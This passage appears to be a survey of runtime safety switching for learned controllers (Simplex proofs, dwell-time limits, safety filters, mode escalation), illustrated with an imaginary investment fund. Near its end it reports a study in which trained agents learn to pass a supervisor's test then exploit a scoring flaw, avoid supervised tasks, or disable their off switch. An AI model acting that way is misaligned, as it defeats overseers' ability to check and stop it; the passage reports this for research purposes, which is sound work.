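A car that can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 8 needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the module checks every tenth of a second, it must switch to braking when 7.51 metres remain. If it checks once per second, it must switch when 20 metres remain, because the car could cover 11 metres and reach 12 metres per second before the next check, and would then need another 9 metres to stop.

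*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut. Designers multiply the fastest possible change of state by the time between checks, shrink the recoverable set by that margin, and switch to the fallback whenever the state is outside the smaller set. This takes little computation during operation, but the fastest possible change may be rare, so the fallback can take over earlier than necessary.

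Nigam and Talcott use automated solvers to prove that the checks are frequent enough to catch dangerous situations and that the fallback returns the system to low risk within a set time. While attempting the proofs, they found a weakness in their risk thresholds. The thresholds depended on speed, so they merged as the car slowed to a stop, which made recovery hard to prove. They solved this by also counting very slow and very distant cars as low-risk.

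The imaginary fund can use the same reasoning to limit its total loss to 20%. Suppose it holds 50% in stocks, its learned controller can buy at most 10 percentage points a day, and its fallback sells 10 points a day until no stocks remain. Assume also that stocks fall by at most 5% a day, and ignore compounding. If the fallback starts today, the fund can lose at most 5% more. If the learned controller stays in control for one more day, it could raise the holding to 60% and lose 3%, and the fund could then lose another 7.5% while the fallback sells. The fund must therefore switch once its loss so far exceeds 9.5%. If it ignored the extra day, it would not switch until its loss exceeded 15%, and its final loss could reach 25.5%.

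If the proof assumed that stocks could fall by 10% a day, the worst case for one more day would double to 21%. The learned controller could then never run at this holding, even in a calm market. The proof would still be valid, but the fund would have no use for the controller. The designers must choose between an assumption that a crash may violate and one that stops the controller from doing most of what they trained it to do.

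### What the proof takes for granted

The basic Simplex proof covers only faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. If the fund runs all three programs on one server, a server crash stops the decision module and the fallback along with the controller.

The guarantee also depends on correct readings. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with systems whose perception may fail. At each step, the controller computes a fallback plan, which ends in a recovery policy that uses only a separate set of measurements. A monitor starts the plan when it detects a perception fault. The system is guaranteed to stay within limits only if the monitor misses no fault, so the designers must also prove something about how reliably the monitor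 detects faults. For the fund, a feed that shows yesterday's prices could make an unrecoverable position look safe.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the recoverable set is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the system switch too early. They calculate much of the set beforehand and adapt it to current conditions during operation. On a physical robot, their system kept a path-following controller trained by imitation within safe limits. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

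A switching rule can keep a system safe without switching early. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives switching conditions for small electricity grids run by neural networks trained with reinforcement learning. In a detailed simulator, control passed to the fallback on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The method also kept the grid safe when the researchers attacked the neural network and gave the safety system only an approximate model, but it required a known bound on that model's error.

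Such a bound is easier to justify for a grid or a car than for a fund. Engineers can measure how well brakes work on a wet road, but nobody can guarantee a maximum fall in tomorrow's stock prices or a buyer for everything the fallback tries to sell. A Simplex proof, like the caps, can therefore give guarantees about the fund's orders, but guarantees about its losses require assumptions about the market.

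### How often a system may switch

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system that switches between individually stable modes stays stable if the switches are rare enough on average. They limit the number of switches N between times s and t as follows:

N ≤ N₀ + (t − s)/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows occasional bursts of switching. The theorem applies to a fixed set of linear systems, each of which returns to equilibrium when run without switching. For every such set there is a value of τ above which the switched system also returns to equilibrium at an exponential rate, whatever N₀ is.

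The proof gives each mode its own measure of energy, a number that grows with the square of the distance from equilibrium. If distances shrink at a rate of at least λ in every mode, energy falls at a rate of at least 2λ. At a switch, the system starts using another mode's measure, by which the same state may have more energy, but never more than μ times as much. After N switches in a time t, the energy is therefore at most μᴺe^(−2λt) times its starting value. Replacing N with its limit shows that the energy dies away if:

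τ > ln μ / 2λ

Suppose λ is 0.5 per second and μ is 4. The stability proof then requires an average dwell time above about 1.39 seconds. With a dwell time of 1.4 seconds and a chatter bound of 3, the system may switch up to 13 times in 14 seconds. A system that switches faster may still be stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A system that is stable in this sense can still be unsafe. Three switches in quick succession could multiply the energy bound by 64, which corresponds to a distance from equilibrium up to eight times as large. The state would eventually return to equilibrium, but it might cross a hard limit first. A designer who needs the state to stay within that limit must prove this separately, for example with the Simplex condition.

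Requiring a minimum average time between switches, rather than a fixed minimum time in every mode, lets a system escalate twice in quick succession and make up for it with a long calm period. Hespanha and Morse warn that with a fixed minimum, some nonlinear systems can diverge to infinity before the time is up. This supports the fund's rule of delaying only the return to looser modes. Hespanha and Morse also prove that hysteresis can keep switching slow enough on average without a fixed minimum.

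The assumption about each mode is the hardest to meet, because nobody may have shown that the learned controller is stable under stress. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) discusses a condition that allows for unstable modes. If the system spends a fraction ρ of its time in them, energy falls at rate p in stable modes and grows at rate q in unstable ones, then the system is stable if:

(ln μ)/τ + qρ < p(1 − ρ)

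With μ still 4, p = 1 per second and q = 0.5, spending a fifth of the time in unstable modes raises the required dwell time from 1.39 to 1.98 seconds. If the share is two thirds or more, no dwell time satisfies the condition. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (2024) uses a related rule that counts only switches into stable modes and the time spent in them, so it never requires a system to stay in an unstable mode.

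The theorem does not limit the fund's losses, since a portfolio has no equilibrium value to which it returns. But the formula for counting switches can still be used to limit trading costs. If each switch between cautious and crisis mode makes the fund trade 35% of its value, at a cost of 0.2% of the amount traded, each switch costs 0.07% of the fund. Switching daily would cost 17.5% over a year of 250 trading days. With an average dwell time of 10 trading days and a chatter bound of 3, the fund could switch at most 28 times in that year, at a cost of just under 2%.

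### Events that no switch can stop

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines the limits of all such runtime protection. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their views. Its fourth chapter models guardrails and circuit breakers as control under partial observation, meaning that the protective system detects only imperfect signs of trouble.

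The chance of leaving the safe region during a given period is at most the sum of three parts:

P(exit) ≤ P(benign exit) + P(exit through an undetected violation) + P(catastrophe)

The system can leave the safe region in three ways. A benign exit results from ordinary fluctuations when nothing has gone wrong. The second kind of exit happens when a violation is under way and the monitor detects it too late or not at all. The third is a catastrophe, a single irreversible event that takes the system out of the safe region at once. If the chances of these exits for the fund were 1%, 3% and 9.5%, respectively, the total chance would be at most 13.5%, and even a perfect monitor could remove only the 3%.

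A violation that develops gradually can be stopped if:

detection delay + reaction time < time to escape

The fund can take longer to react to a crisis than to detect it. With the daily limit from the worked example, it needs four trading days to reduce its stocks from 58% to the crisis cap of 25%. If the volatility reading arrives a day late, the response takes five days. If the market pushes the fund past its loss limit in three days, the scheme cannot prevent it, even with an instant reading.

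For an irreversible event, Nagaraj and Lee reach a stronger conclusion: the chance of leaving the safe region is the same under every runtime policy. If such events occur at random with a constant hazard rate L, the chance of at least one during a time T is:

1 − exp(−LT)

Suppose the fund's controller can make irreversible payments, and a ruinous one occurs on average once in 50 years. The hazard rate L is then 0.02 per year, and the chance of ruin within five years is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Halving L would reduce that chance to about 4.9%. Removing the controller's ability to make payments would reduce the chance of ruin from this source to zero.

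The result depends on an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that the runtime policy cannot influence when the irreversible event occurs. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. In their third chapter, they similarly prove that more review does not reduce the harm if review cannot intercept the irreversible event. So the theorems are useful only if one can tell which real events satisfy their assumptions.

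If a separate program checks each of the fund's payments before the bank receives it and stops nine out of ten ruinous ones, the hazard rate falls to 0.002 and the five-year chance of a ruinous payment falls to about 1%. If half of the ruinous payments would occur during market crises, switching to a crisis mode that forbids payments would by itself lower the chance to 4.9%, provided the trigger always fires before the payment. Nagaraj and Lee could reply that both measures are prevention, since they stop the action before it happens. That seems right, so the theorem counts against monitors that can respond only after the action, not against checking actions in advance or modes that withdraw dangerous permissions.

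Some events do satisfy the assumption. If stocks fall by 30% while the exchange is closed, the fund cannot sell in time under any rule. It loses 18% of its value if it holds 60% in stocks and 7.5% if it holds 25%, so the loss depends only on the share it chose beforehand. In their third chapter, Nagaraj and Lee treat lower exposure as effective for the same reason.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that spreading the work over many AI agents does not remove this risk if all the agents use the same underlying model. In a simulation with a shock common to all agents, a measure of the worst average harm levelled off at about 1.3 as agents were added. Without the common shock, it fell towards 0.3. The inputs were chosen for illustration, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but does not measure the danger in real markets. Ten funds that use the same controller should not rely on one another for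 stability when it fails.

### When the limits have no solution

Caps on individual trades can come with a proof of their own. Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, describes a learned controller that hedges options, meaning that it trades to offset the risk of changes in their value. As in the fund, the system replaces each proposed trade with the closest permitted one, which an optimisation program finds. One of the limits is:

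h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

The function h is zero or positive when the system is within its safe limits, and α is a setting greater than 0 and at most 1. For the fund, h could be the cap minus the share of stocks. With a cap of 60%, a holding of 50% and α equal to 0.5, h is 10 today and must be at least 5 tomorrow, so the holding may rise to 55% at most. The next day it may rise to 57.5%, and it can keep approaching the cap but never cross it.

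Zhang's guarantee is that a system starting within the safe limits will stay there if the optimisation is feasible with zero slack. Feasible means that at least one trade satisfies every limit. Slack is the amount by which the program may break a limit to return an answer when no such trade exists. The guarantee allows for errors in the market model only up to a fixed size.

A mode switch can break both conditions at once. On day 5 of the worked example, the fund holds 58% in stocks when crisis mode lowers the cap from 60% to 25%. The holding was within the old cap, but the new cap drops h from 2 to −33, so the fund no longer starts within the safe limits. With α at 0.5, h must recover to at least −16.5, so the fund can hold at most 41.5% in stocks. But under the daily limit, the holding can't fall below 48%. The program has to use 6.5 points of slack or break the daily limit, and the guarantee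 covers neither choice.

Zhang also states conditions under which the program always has a solution, even in stressed markets. These conditions include suitable limits on trade sizes and holdings, and a no-trade band that narrows as the options approach expiry. The fund could take the same approach by lowering its cap no faster than it can sell, but that would delay the protection crisis mode is meant to provide. Jäger and colleagues warn more generally that safety filters of this kind may have no solution when limits conflict or actions have a maximum size, and that a slow or failed solver also undermines the guarantee.

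In Zhang's simulations, the controller never broke a hard limit when the program was feasible with zero slack. This suggests the software works as intended but adds little to the proof, because a solution with zero slack satisfies the limits by definition. The markets were also synthetic. An owner would learn more from how often the program needed slack in a crisis and how much it needed. Tail-Safe logs the slack at each step, so the fund could also use it to trigger escalation when the limits start to conflict.

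### Giving control back after a breach

A scheme that switches permanently to the fallback at the first breach of a limit is the easiest to prove safe. After the switch, only the verified controller runs, so chatter is impossible. But the learned controller may have been about to recover. For example, the fund could breach its 60% cap just because stocks rose overnight. The learned controller might have sold the excess in the morning, but under this scheme it would never trade again.

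One answer is to switch at the last moment when the fallback can still succeed, rather than at the first breach. The learned controller keeps control until then, even if it has crossed a softer limit. But that moment may pass before anything looks wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed attempts by a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, going back to saved points in each attempt to test whether the robot could still have succeeded from there. When the policy continued on its own, only 14 of the 66 failures had any point from which it could recover. With a scripted recovery routine, 33 did. In the 14 cases, the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220, and where the robot later dropped the object, a median of 34 steps before the drop. The alarms often came after the last recoverable point.

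In 32 of the failures, neither method worked. At least one method could have saved the other 34, and the scripted routine could have saved 33 of those, so taking control from the policy would rarely have been a mistake. However, the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every attempt in which the policy got into difficulty and recovered by itself, and the objection is about those cases.

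Another approach is to certify only the recovery mode, not the learned controller, as Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) do in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*. They calculate beforehand a tube of safe states around a reference path. If the system switches to the recovery mode anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the path shrinks exponentially. At a rate of 0.5 per second, for example, 13.5% of the original distance would remain after four seconds. The system therefore has no reason to switch away from the learned controller for an aggressive or unusual move inside the tube. In simulated drone flights past obstacles, this method did better than filters that adjust the controller's actions near the edge of the safe region. On a full-scale racing car in the rain, it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip.

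The proof still needs an accurate enough model of the recovery mode, and it covers a single switch from the learned controller to that mode. That switch can occur at any time while the system is inside the tube, so the learned controller could take over again after a recovery. The same proof would then apply to the next switch if the monitor makes it before the system leaves the tube. Jäger and colleagues' version of Simplex also gives control back once the system has recovered. To return to the learned controller, the fund would need two separate tests: the calm readings that its mode rules require, and a check that the fallback could still keep losses within the limit after one more day of learned trading.

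## Simulation experiments with learned controllers

A Simplex proof allows for the worst the learned controller could do before the fallback takes over. Simulations can show what a particular controller does under stress, and the benefits and drawbacks of a switching rule. If controllers became cautious on their own when conditions worsened, outside rules would add little.

### Whether learning alone produces caution

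Yıldız and colleagues tested this with portfolios. Each day, their controller divides its money among ten exchange-traded funds, five holding stocks, three holding bonds and two holding gold or silver. A hidden Markov model, which is a statistical method for inferring a state that can't be observed directly, uses eight measures of market stress to label each day as bull, bear or crisis. The label determines six limits. Stocks must make up 40 to 80% of the portfolio in a bull market, 15 to 50% in a bear market and at most 30% in a crisis. Other limits cover bonds, commodities and concentration. The training data ran from 2005 to 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to May 2026 and included 97 crisis days.

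The controller that raised its stock allocation from 55% in bull markets to 68% in crises was rewarded only for daily return, with no penalty for risk. The table compares it with controllers that learned the limits and with two portfolios that involve no learning. Figures for the learned controllers are averages over five copies, and "largest fall" means the largest drop from a peak to a later low.

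| Portfolio | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, knows the label only | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92% | 29% |
| Learned, loses reward for breaches | 33.4% | 56.5% | 59% | 23% |
| Learned, rules in the training objective (lower weight) | 6.0% | 14.9% | 42% | 25% |
| Learned, rules in the training objective (higher weight) | 4.8% | 25.2% | 40% | 25% |
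| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 58% | 21% |
| Equal weights at all times | 7.2% | 100% | 70% | 20% |

Constrained training produced some caution, but how much depended on the method. The controller that lost reward for each breach could still break a limit when the extra return exceeded the penalty, and it did so on more than half of crisis days. Only the method that Yıldız and colleagues propose reduced that share to between 15 and 25%. The higher of the two rule weights gave the worse result in crises, but the standard deviations between copies were 15 and 22 percentage points, so we cannot tell from this experiment which weight is better.

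The remaining breaches were mostly shallow, typically 4.6 percentage points beyond the limit, compared with about 20 for controllers that had not learned the rules. The controller was slow to sell stocks in crises and to buy them back in bull markets. At the lower weight, it broke the limits on 26% of days at the start of a crisis (days one to three) and on 12% of later crisis days. Yıldız and colleagues attribute about a third of the crisis breaches to delay in the regime detector, but a late label alone cannot explain them, because the audit used the same label as the controller. The controller also saw the labels of the previous five days, which may have slowed its response.

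Using one label for both purposes also limits what the breach rate can measure. If the detector labels a crash as a bull market, a controller with 80% in stocks counts as compliant that day. The imaginary fund's records could likewise show full compliance while the fund was in the wrong mode.

A controller can also have a low breach rate while ignoring the mode. Yıldız and colleagues repeated the training with limits that overlapped more and more between regimes. Breaches fell from 4.8% of days to none, but the difference in stock holdings between regimes shrank from 26 percentage points to 1, because the controller kept to a portfolio that was acceptable in every regime. A learned controller in the fund could do the same by always holding 20% in stocks, since the fund sets caps but no minimum. An owner who wants the controller to use its freedom in normal mode therefore has to measure how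 its holdings change between modes, as well as whether they stay within the caps.

### Blending the learned action with a fixed target

The controller in *PPO-HRAP* relies less on learning, because the position it takes is a weighted average of a rule's target (60%) and the learned proposal (40%). It trades a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its position can range from −100% to 100%, and a negative position gains when the index falls. The rule's target is 100% when the market is rising and calm, 50% when it is rising but stressed, and −80% when it is falling in a crisis.

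The blend limits the positions the network can take. When the market is falling in a crisis, the executed position must lie between −88% and −8%, whatever the network proposes. When the market is rising and calm, the position must be at least 20%. The rule sets the crisis target only when the VIX indicates a crisis and recent prices are falling, so in a sharp recovery with high volatility, the target goes back to 50%.

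In a test on 2020 to 2022, the blended controller returned 27.6%, while holding the index returned 17.6%. Its largest fall was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for the index. The same learning algorithm without the rule, rewarded only for returns, learned to hold the index throughout. Blending therefore made the controller more cautious than training on returns alone did. The blended controller's average exposure was 43% when volatility was high and 88% when it was low. Over five random seeds, its return averaged 27.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Single runs on two other US stock indices also beat holding those indices, but they covered the same three years and so the same crises.

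The controller traded about 51 times the value of its portfolio over the three years, compared with once for holding the index. The simulation charged 0.1% of each trade, so trading cost roughly 5% of the portfolio's value. If the charge were 0.3% and the controller made the same trades, its return would fall to about 15%, below that of the index. The rule probably contributes to the heavy trading, since it has neither hysteresis nor dwell time. When a falling market moves from stressed to crisis, the target drops from −10% to −80%, which moves the executed position by 42 percentage points even if the learned proposal stays the same. A VIX reading that wavered around the threshold could cause that trade repeatedly. The paper does not test the rule with hysteresis or a dwell time.

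It is also unclear how much the learned part contributes. The developers tested weights on the rule from 30 to 70% on data from 2018 and 2019. Each increase in the weight reduced the largest fall, from 18.9% at the lowest weight to 16.5% at the highest, and the return peaked at a weight of 60%. The paper reports no test of the rule alone, at a weight of 100%. This is a serious omission because, in the experiment by Yıldız and colleagues, a fixed rule had a higher return relative to its risk than any of the controllers trained to obey the limits.

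The comparisons with other learned controllers in *PPO-HRAP* are unreliable. One of these controllers, trained with an algorithm called SAC, had a largest fall of 34.1% in the main run, but a second table gives it an average largest fall of 4.7% over five runs that include the same seed. The two figures cannot both be right, because one run at 34.1% would bring the average of five to at least 6.8%. If the second table is correct, SAC earned less than the blended controller but had a better return for its risk, without using any rule. The comparison with holding the index does not have this problem.

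### Escalating when the error rate may be too high

Both portfolio experiments used market conditions as the trigger. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an estimate of how often the learned system is wrong. Its test systems classify images and do not control anything, but the switching problem is similar. One system checks tissue images for tumours across a series of hospitals with different scanners and stains. Another recognises objects as the pictures change from photographs to sketches and paintings. A third classifies small images from a standard set as artificial changes are made to them.

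The system regularly asks for the correct labels of a random sample of recent images. It then calculates a risk certificate, an upper bound on its current error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is at most 20%, the system continues and may make corrections that need few resources. If the bound is higher, it sends images to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules a return to an earlier version or retraining. Waiting periods limit how often it can do either.

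Lamaakal and colleagues compared the controller with and without the certificate. A violation is a time step on which the true error rate of the automated answers exceeds 20%.

| Test | Violations without certificate | Violations with certificate | Increase in cost | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 7 | 0 | 32% | 98 → 62 |
| Objects in changing styles | 11 | 1 | 32% | 141 → 88 |
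| Artificial changes | 8 | 0 | 26% | 84 → 58 |

A system that only raised alarms had 46 to 63 violations, so most of the improvement came from simply acting on the alarms. The certificate removed nearly all the remaining violations. On the tissue images, it also reduced unnecessary interventions from 16% to 10% of the steps where the error rate was already acceptable.

However, the published settings do not fit these results. The system requests at most 64 labels per check. With n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the formula is 0.30, so even if all 64 answers were correct, the bound would be 30%. This is above the 20% limit, so the system would hand over images all the time. The experiments must have used more labels or a different bound than the paper describes. The costs are also puzzling, because adapting the model costs one unit per step, yet a system that adapted on every step had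 a total cost of only 64 units in a test where recovery alone could take 260 steps. The results support the general idea of checking performance before carrying on, but they do not establish what the certificate, as written, achieves or costs.

Handing a decision to a reviewer is also easier in the simulation than it would be for the fund, because an unclassified image can wait and the next image does not depend on the answer. The fund's stocks would keep changing in value while it waited for a reviewer, and each day's trade determines what it holds the next day.

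### Smoothing the trigger

Noise in any of these triggers can cause chatter. Li, in *RSCA*, measured how much smoothing reduces it, mainly on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A fast learned policy handles familiar conditions, and a slower planner simulates possible actions when conditions look unfamiliar. The trigger is the disagreement between five neural networks that predict what the cart and pole will do next. A formula converts the disagreement into a signal between 0 and 1 and smooths it:

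α today = 0.9 × α yesterday + 0.1 × new signal

The system counts as in planning mode when α is at least 0.5. Li calls this method hysteresis, but it has only one threshold and works by averaging over time. With strong noise in the trigger's readings, the unsmoothed version switched 25.1 times per episode and the smoothed version once. A few extreme episodes account for much of the unsmoothed figure, which had a standard deviation of about 101 when gravity was low.

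Smoothing led to more failures when conditions changed sharply. Li raised the strength of gravity in the simulation from 9.8 to 15 metres per second squared, without adding noise. At the highest setting, the smoothed version failed in 20% of episodes and the unsmoothed version in none. Elsewhere the paper puts the additional failures at about 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the formula does cause a delay. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, α takes seven steps to pass 0.5. The fund had only two readings at crisis level in its 15-day example, so it would never have entered crisis mode under a trigger smoothed this way. Li suggests a version with two thresholds as future work.

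The chatter test did not show that fewer switches made the system safer. The noise affected only the trigger, while both controllers received the true position of the cart and pole. The failure rate did not get worse with smoothing, but Li does not report that it improved. The mode also does not determine which controller acts, because at each step the system chooses the planner at random with probability α. When α is 0.7, it still uses the learned policy about 30% of the time. The switch count therefore measures how often α crossed one half. A reviewer could not determine which controller acted at each step without a record of the random draws.

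### Learning the rules from failures

In these experiments, people chose the conditions that would trigger a change, whereas Hè and colleagues used a search to find them. Their method, REGUARD, finds conditions in which a learned network controller does badly, replays them with conventional methods, and compares the best method's decisions with the learned controller's. It labels each risky situation by whether the learned controller should have backed off or pushed harder. It then learns simple threshold rules that recognise such situations and adjust the controller's action by a limited amount. When no rule applies, the controller's action is unchanged.

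The rules can reveal faults that an average score would hide. Park, a controller that assigns computing jobs to servers, sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers in one scenario while fast servers were idle. One learned rule detects when a small job arrives while a particular slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room. Other rules then make the fast servers available. An operator can read these conditions and check whether they make sense, which is much harder to do with the network's weights.

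In the first round, the rules removed 79 to 85% of the three controllers' performance gap on the difficult scenarios. After each round, Hè and colleagues searched again for the protected controller's worst cases and learned new rules. For Sage, which controls sending rates, the gap in the worst cases fell from 64% to 4% after three rounds. Performance in normal conditions also improved slightly, whereas retraining made Sage's gap there up to 15 times as large. The rules also helped on difficult scenarios produced by other search methods, so they were useful beyond the examples used to learn them. The extra computation was small, raising the time Sage needed from 41% to at most 50% of its 10-millisecond control interval.

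Unlike a mode scheme, these rules depend only on the current situation, so nothing like a dwell time keeps a correction in place. They can also make the controller act more aggressively. Sage failed on a link that occasionally lost packets because it slowed down too much, and a cautious mode with a lower cap on the sending rate would have made the failure worse. Only tightening limits makes sense if the danger lies in doing too much, which is a reasonable assumption for the fund's losses in a crash but not for every controller.

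A rule that makes one sender faster could slow down others, and the experiments do not test for this. Sage's score covers only its own speed, delay and losses, and Hè and colleagues leave fairness between several users of a link to future work. The gap is also measured against a small set of known methods. A fund has no equally clear reference, since the portfolio that did best in one crash may have done so by luck.

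### Whether to watch the market or the model

The fund's trigger is market volatility, which may be a poor guide to whether the learned controller still works. Sanderink (2026), in *When Alpha Breaks*, tested this with a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks. The strategy buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and bets against the ten lowest. In 2024 a rally in AI stocks made the rankings less reliable. The average correlation between a stock's rank and its return over the next 20 trading days fell from 0.072 to 0.010, and over longer periods it became negative.

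Sanderink compared two gates for deciding whether the strategy should trade on a given day, one based on the VIX and the other on the model's recent accuracy. Each gate was measured by the chance that it scored a day on which the model worked higher than a day on which it failed. The accuracy gate achieved 0.72 and the VIX gate 0.449, while guessing would achieve 0.5. At the chosen threshold, the model worked on 80% of the days when the accuracy gate allowed trading, but the gate kept the strategy out of the market 47% of the time. Its decision was correct in seven of the eight selected periods, which comprised five crises and three calm periods.

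Volatility may still be a useful trigger for the fund. A fund that owns stocks loses money in a crash even if its controller works as well as usual, while Sanderink's strategy holds bets in both directions, so a general fall in the market need not hurt it. But the result shows that a volatility trigger can miss a failure of the model. The fund could use both measures and apply the more restrictive mode, as it would with any two triggers.

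An accuracy gate has its own delay, because the result of a 20-day ranking is known only after 20 trading days. A two-week failure could be over before the gate receives any evidence of it. The gate could also be slow to detect a gradual decline, because older successes keep the recent average up. A shorter averaging period would reduce this second delay but make the gate more sensitive to chance.

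Sanderink also tried limiting individual positions according to how uncertain their rankings were. Reducing every position in proportion to its uncertainty hurt performance, because the stocks with the strongest signals also tended to have the most uncertain rankings. Capping only the most uncertain 15% worked better. The paper reports two sets of results for adding this cap to the gate. From 2024 onward, the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) rose from 0.375 to 0.925 in one set and from 0.191 to 0.316 in the other. Over the whole period, it fell slightly in one set and rose in the other, so the benefit outside the stressed period is doubtful.

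The same strategy without the gate had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 from 2024. Sanderink warns against comparing this directly with the gated figures, which include many days without trading. But it shows that a strategy can remain profitable when its ranking accuracy falls, so an owner who stops trading at each such fall may miss a good deal of return.

### Three modes compared with two

None of these experiments varied the number of modes while keeping the controller, triggers and data the same. Lamaakal and colleagues use two main modes, as does Li. Sanderink's experiment has a choice between trading and not trading, and *PPO-HRAP* has seven target positions. Their tasks differ too much for a comparison to show whether a cautious mode is worth adding to normal and crisis modes.

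The closest thing to such a test is implicit in the results of Yıldız and colleagues. Their fixed rule starts from equal weights, with 50% in stocks, and changes the portfolio only as far as the current limits require. Equal weights already satisfy the limits for both bull and bear markets, so the middle of the three modes never changed the portfolio. Comparing the rule with constant equal weights therefore isolates the effect of the crisis mode, which cut stocks to 30% on 97 days.

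The crisis mode did little good in this test. It lowered the total return from 70% to 58% and increased the largest fall from 20% to 21%. The average loss on the worst 5% of days improved only from 1.74% to 1.69%. One likely reason is that the label arrived after part of a fall and the fixed rule then missed part of the recovery. The test years also included no crash on the scale of 2008, when lower exposure for many months could have mattered far more. The simulation set trading costs to zero, and including them would have made the crisis mode look slightly worse.

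The small number of crises also limits the other market experiments. Running a controller with five random seeds shows how much its training varies, but all five copies face the same few crashes. Tuning also limits what the experiments show. Li chose the settings of the smoothed trigger at an intermediate strength of gravity in the same task, and Lamaakal and colleagues estimated the benefit of each action on artificial changes to the same image collections. A threshold that works on such data may be badly placed for kinds of stress that nobody simulated.

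A direct test of the fund's cautious mode would run the same controller through many different crises twice, once with all three modes and once with only the normal and crisis modes. It would measure the losses avoided, the returns given up and the cost of the extra trades. It would also need a version that applies the fixed caps to a simple portfolio instead of the learned controller, because in the one experiment above that included such a version, the simple portfolio earned more relative to its risk than any controller trained to follow the rules.

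## How training and switching rules affect each other

Caps affect both what a controller does and what it learns. Suppose the imaginary fund keeps training its controller while the mode scheme runs. When a cap changes a proposal, the fund earns its return on the executed action. The training program has to credit that return to either the proposed or the executed action, and this choice determines what the controller learns about its limits.

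### Credit for the proposed or the executed action

Suppose the controller can only buy stocks or hold what it has on a crisis day. From training in calm markets, it estimates that buying earns 3 points and holding earns 1. Buying in a crisis would lose 5 points, but crisis mode replaces every purchase with holding, which earns 1.

| What the training program does | Estimate for buying | What the controller proposes | Average daily result if the caps disappear |
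|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the executed action | stays at 3 | buying | −5 |
| Credits the proposed action | falls to 1 | either, at random | −2 |
| Credits the proposed action and deducts 1 point per override | falls to 0 | holding | 1 |

While the caps work, the fund holds every day with either method. The first controller never learns that buying is harmful, because no purchase goes through. The second learns that buying and holding have the same result, which is true only under the caps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this as a choice between treating the safeguard as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy. The learner's action is the proposed action if the safeguard is part of the environment, and the executed action if it is part of the policy.

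*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what various algorithms learn when something changes their actions. Q-learning attributes each outcome to the executed action and assumes that the best action will go through at every later step. Langlois and Everitt prove that it learns the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. The proof requires the system to execute every action in every situation again and again. A strict cap prevents this, so the first controller in the example keeps its outdated estimate. The proof also covers only learners that store a separate value for each situation and action, not neural networks.

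Other algorithms do respond to overrides. Empirical Sarsa estimates future reward from the actions the system actually executes, so it takes later overrides into account but not the current one. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, however they get it. Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms on a task that an agent can do in simulation or for real, with a 10% chance of getting the option it did not choose. Completing the task gives 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring adds one point either way. If the agent gets the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

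| Policy | Chosen task | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | real | completes | completes | 1.8 |

The three algorithms learned these policies in all 100 training runs, and the averages follow from the rewards. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the supervised task, while evolution strategies learned to pass the supervisor's test and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious.

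But ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In a second test, an agent could disable its own off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky that made its later moves partly random. Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action the program records. If it records the action before the whisky alters it, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

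The fund's controller has little influence over market volatility, which triggers the switch. If the fund's own losses were the trigger instead, a controller that responds to overrides could learn to keep losses just below the threshold, as human traders might when a trading halt is near.

The training data should therefore contain both the action the policy proposed and the action that was executed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train its model of the world, because the world responded to the executed action.

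### Whether controllers come to depend on the safety layer

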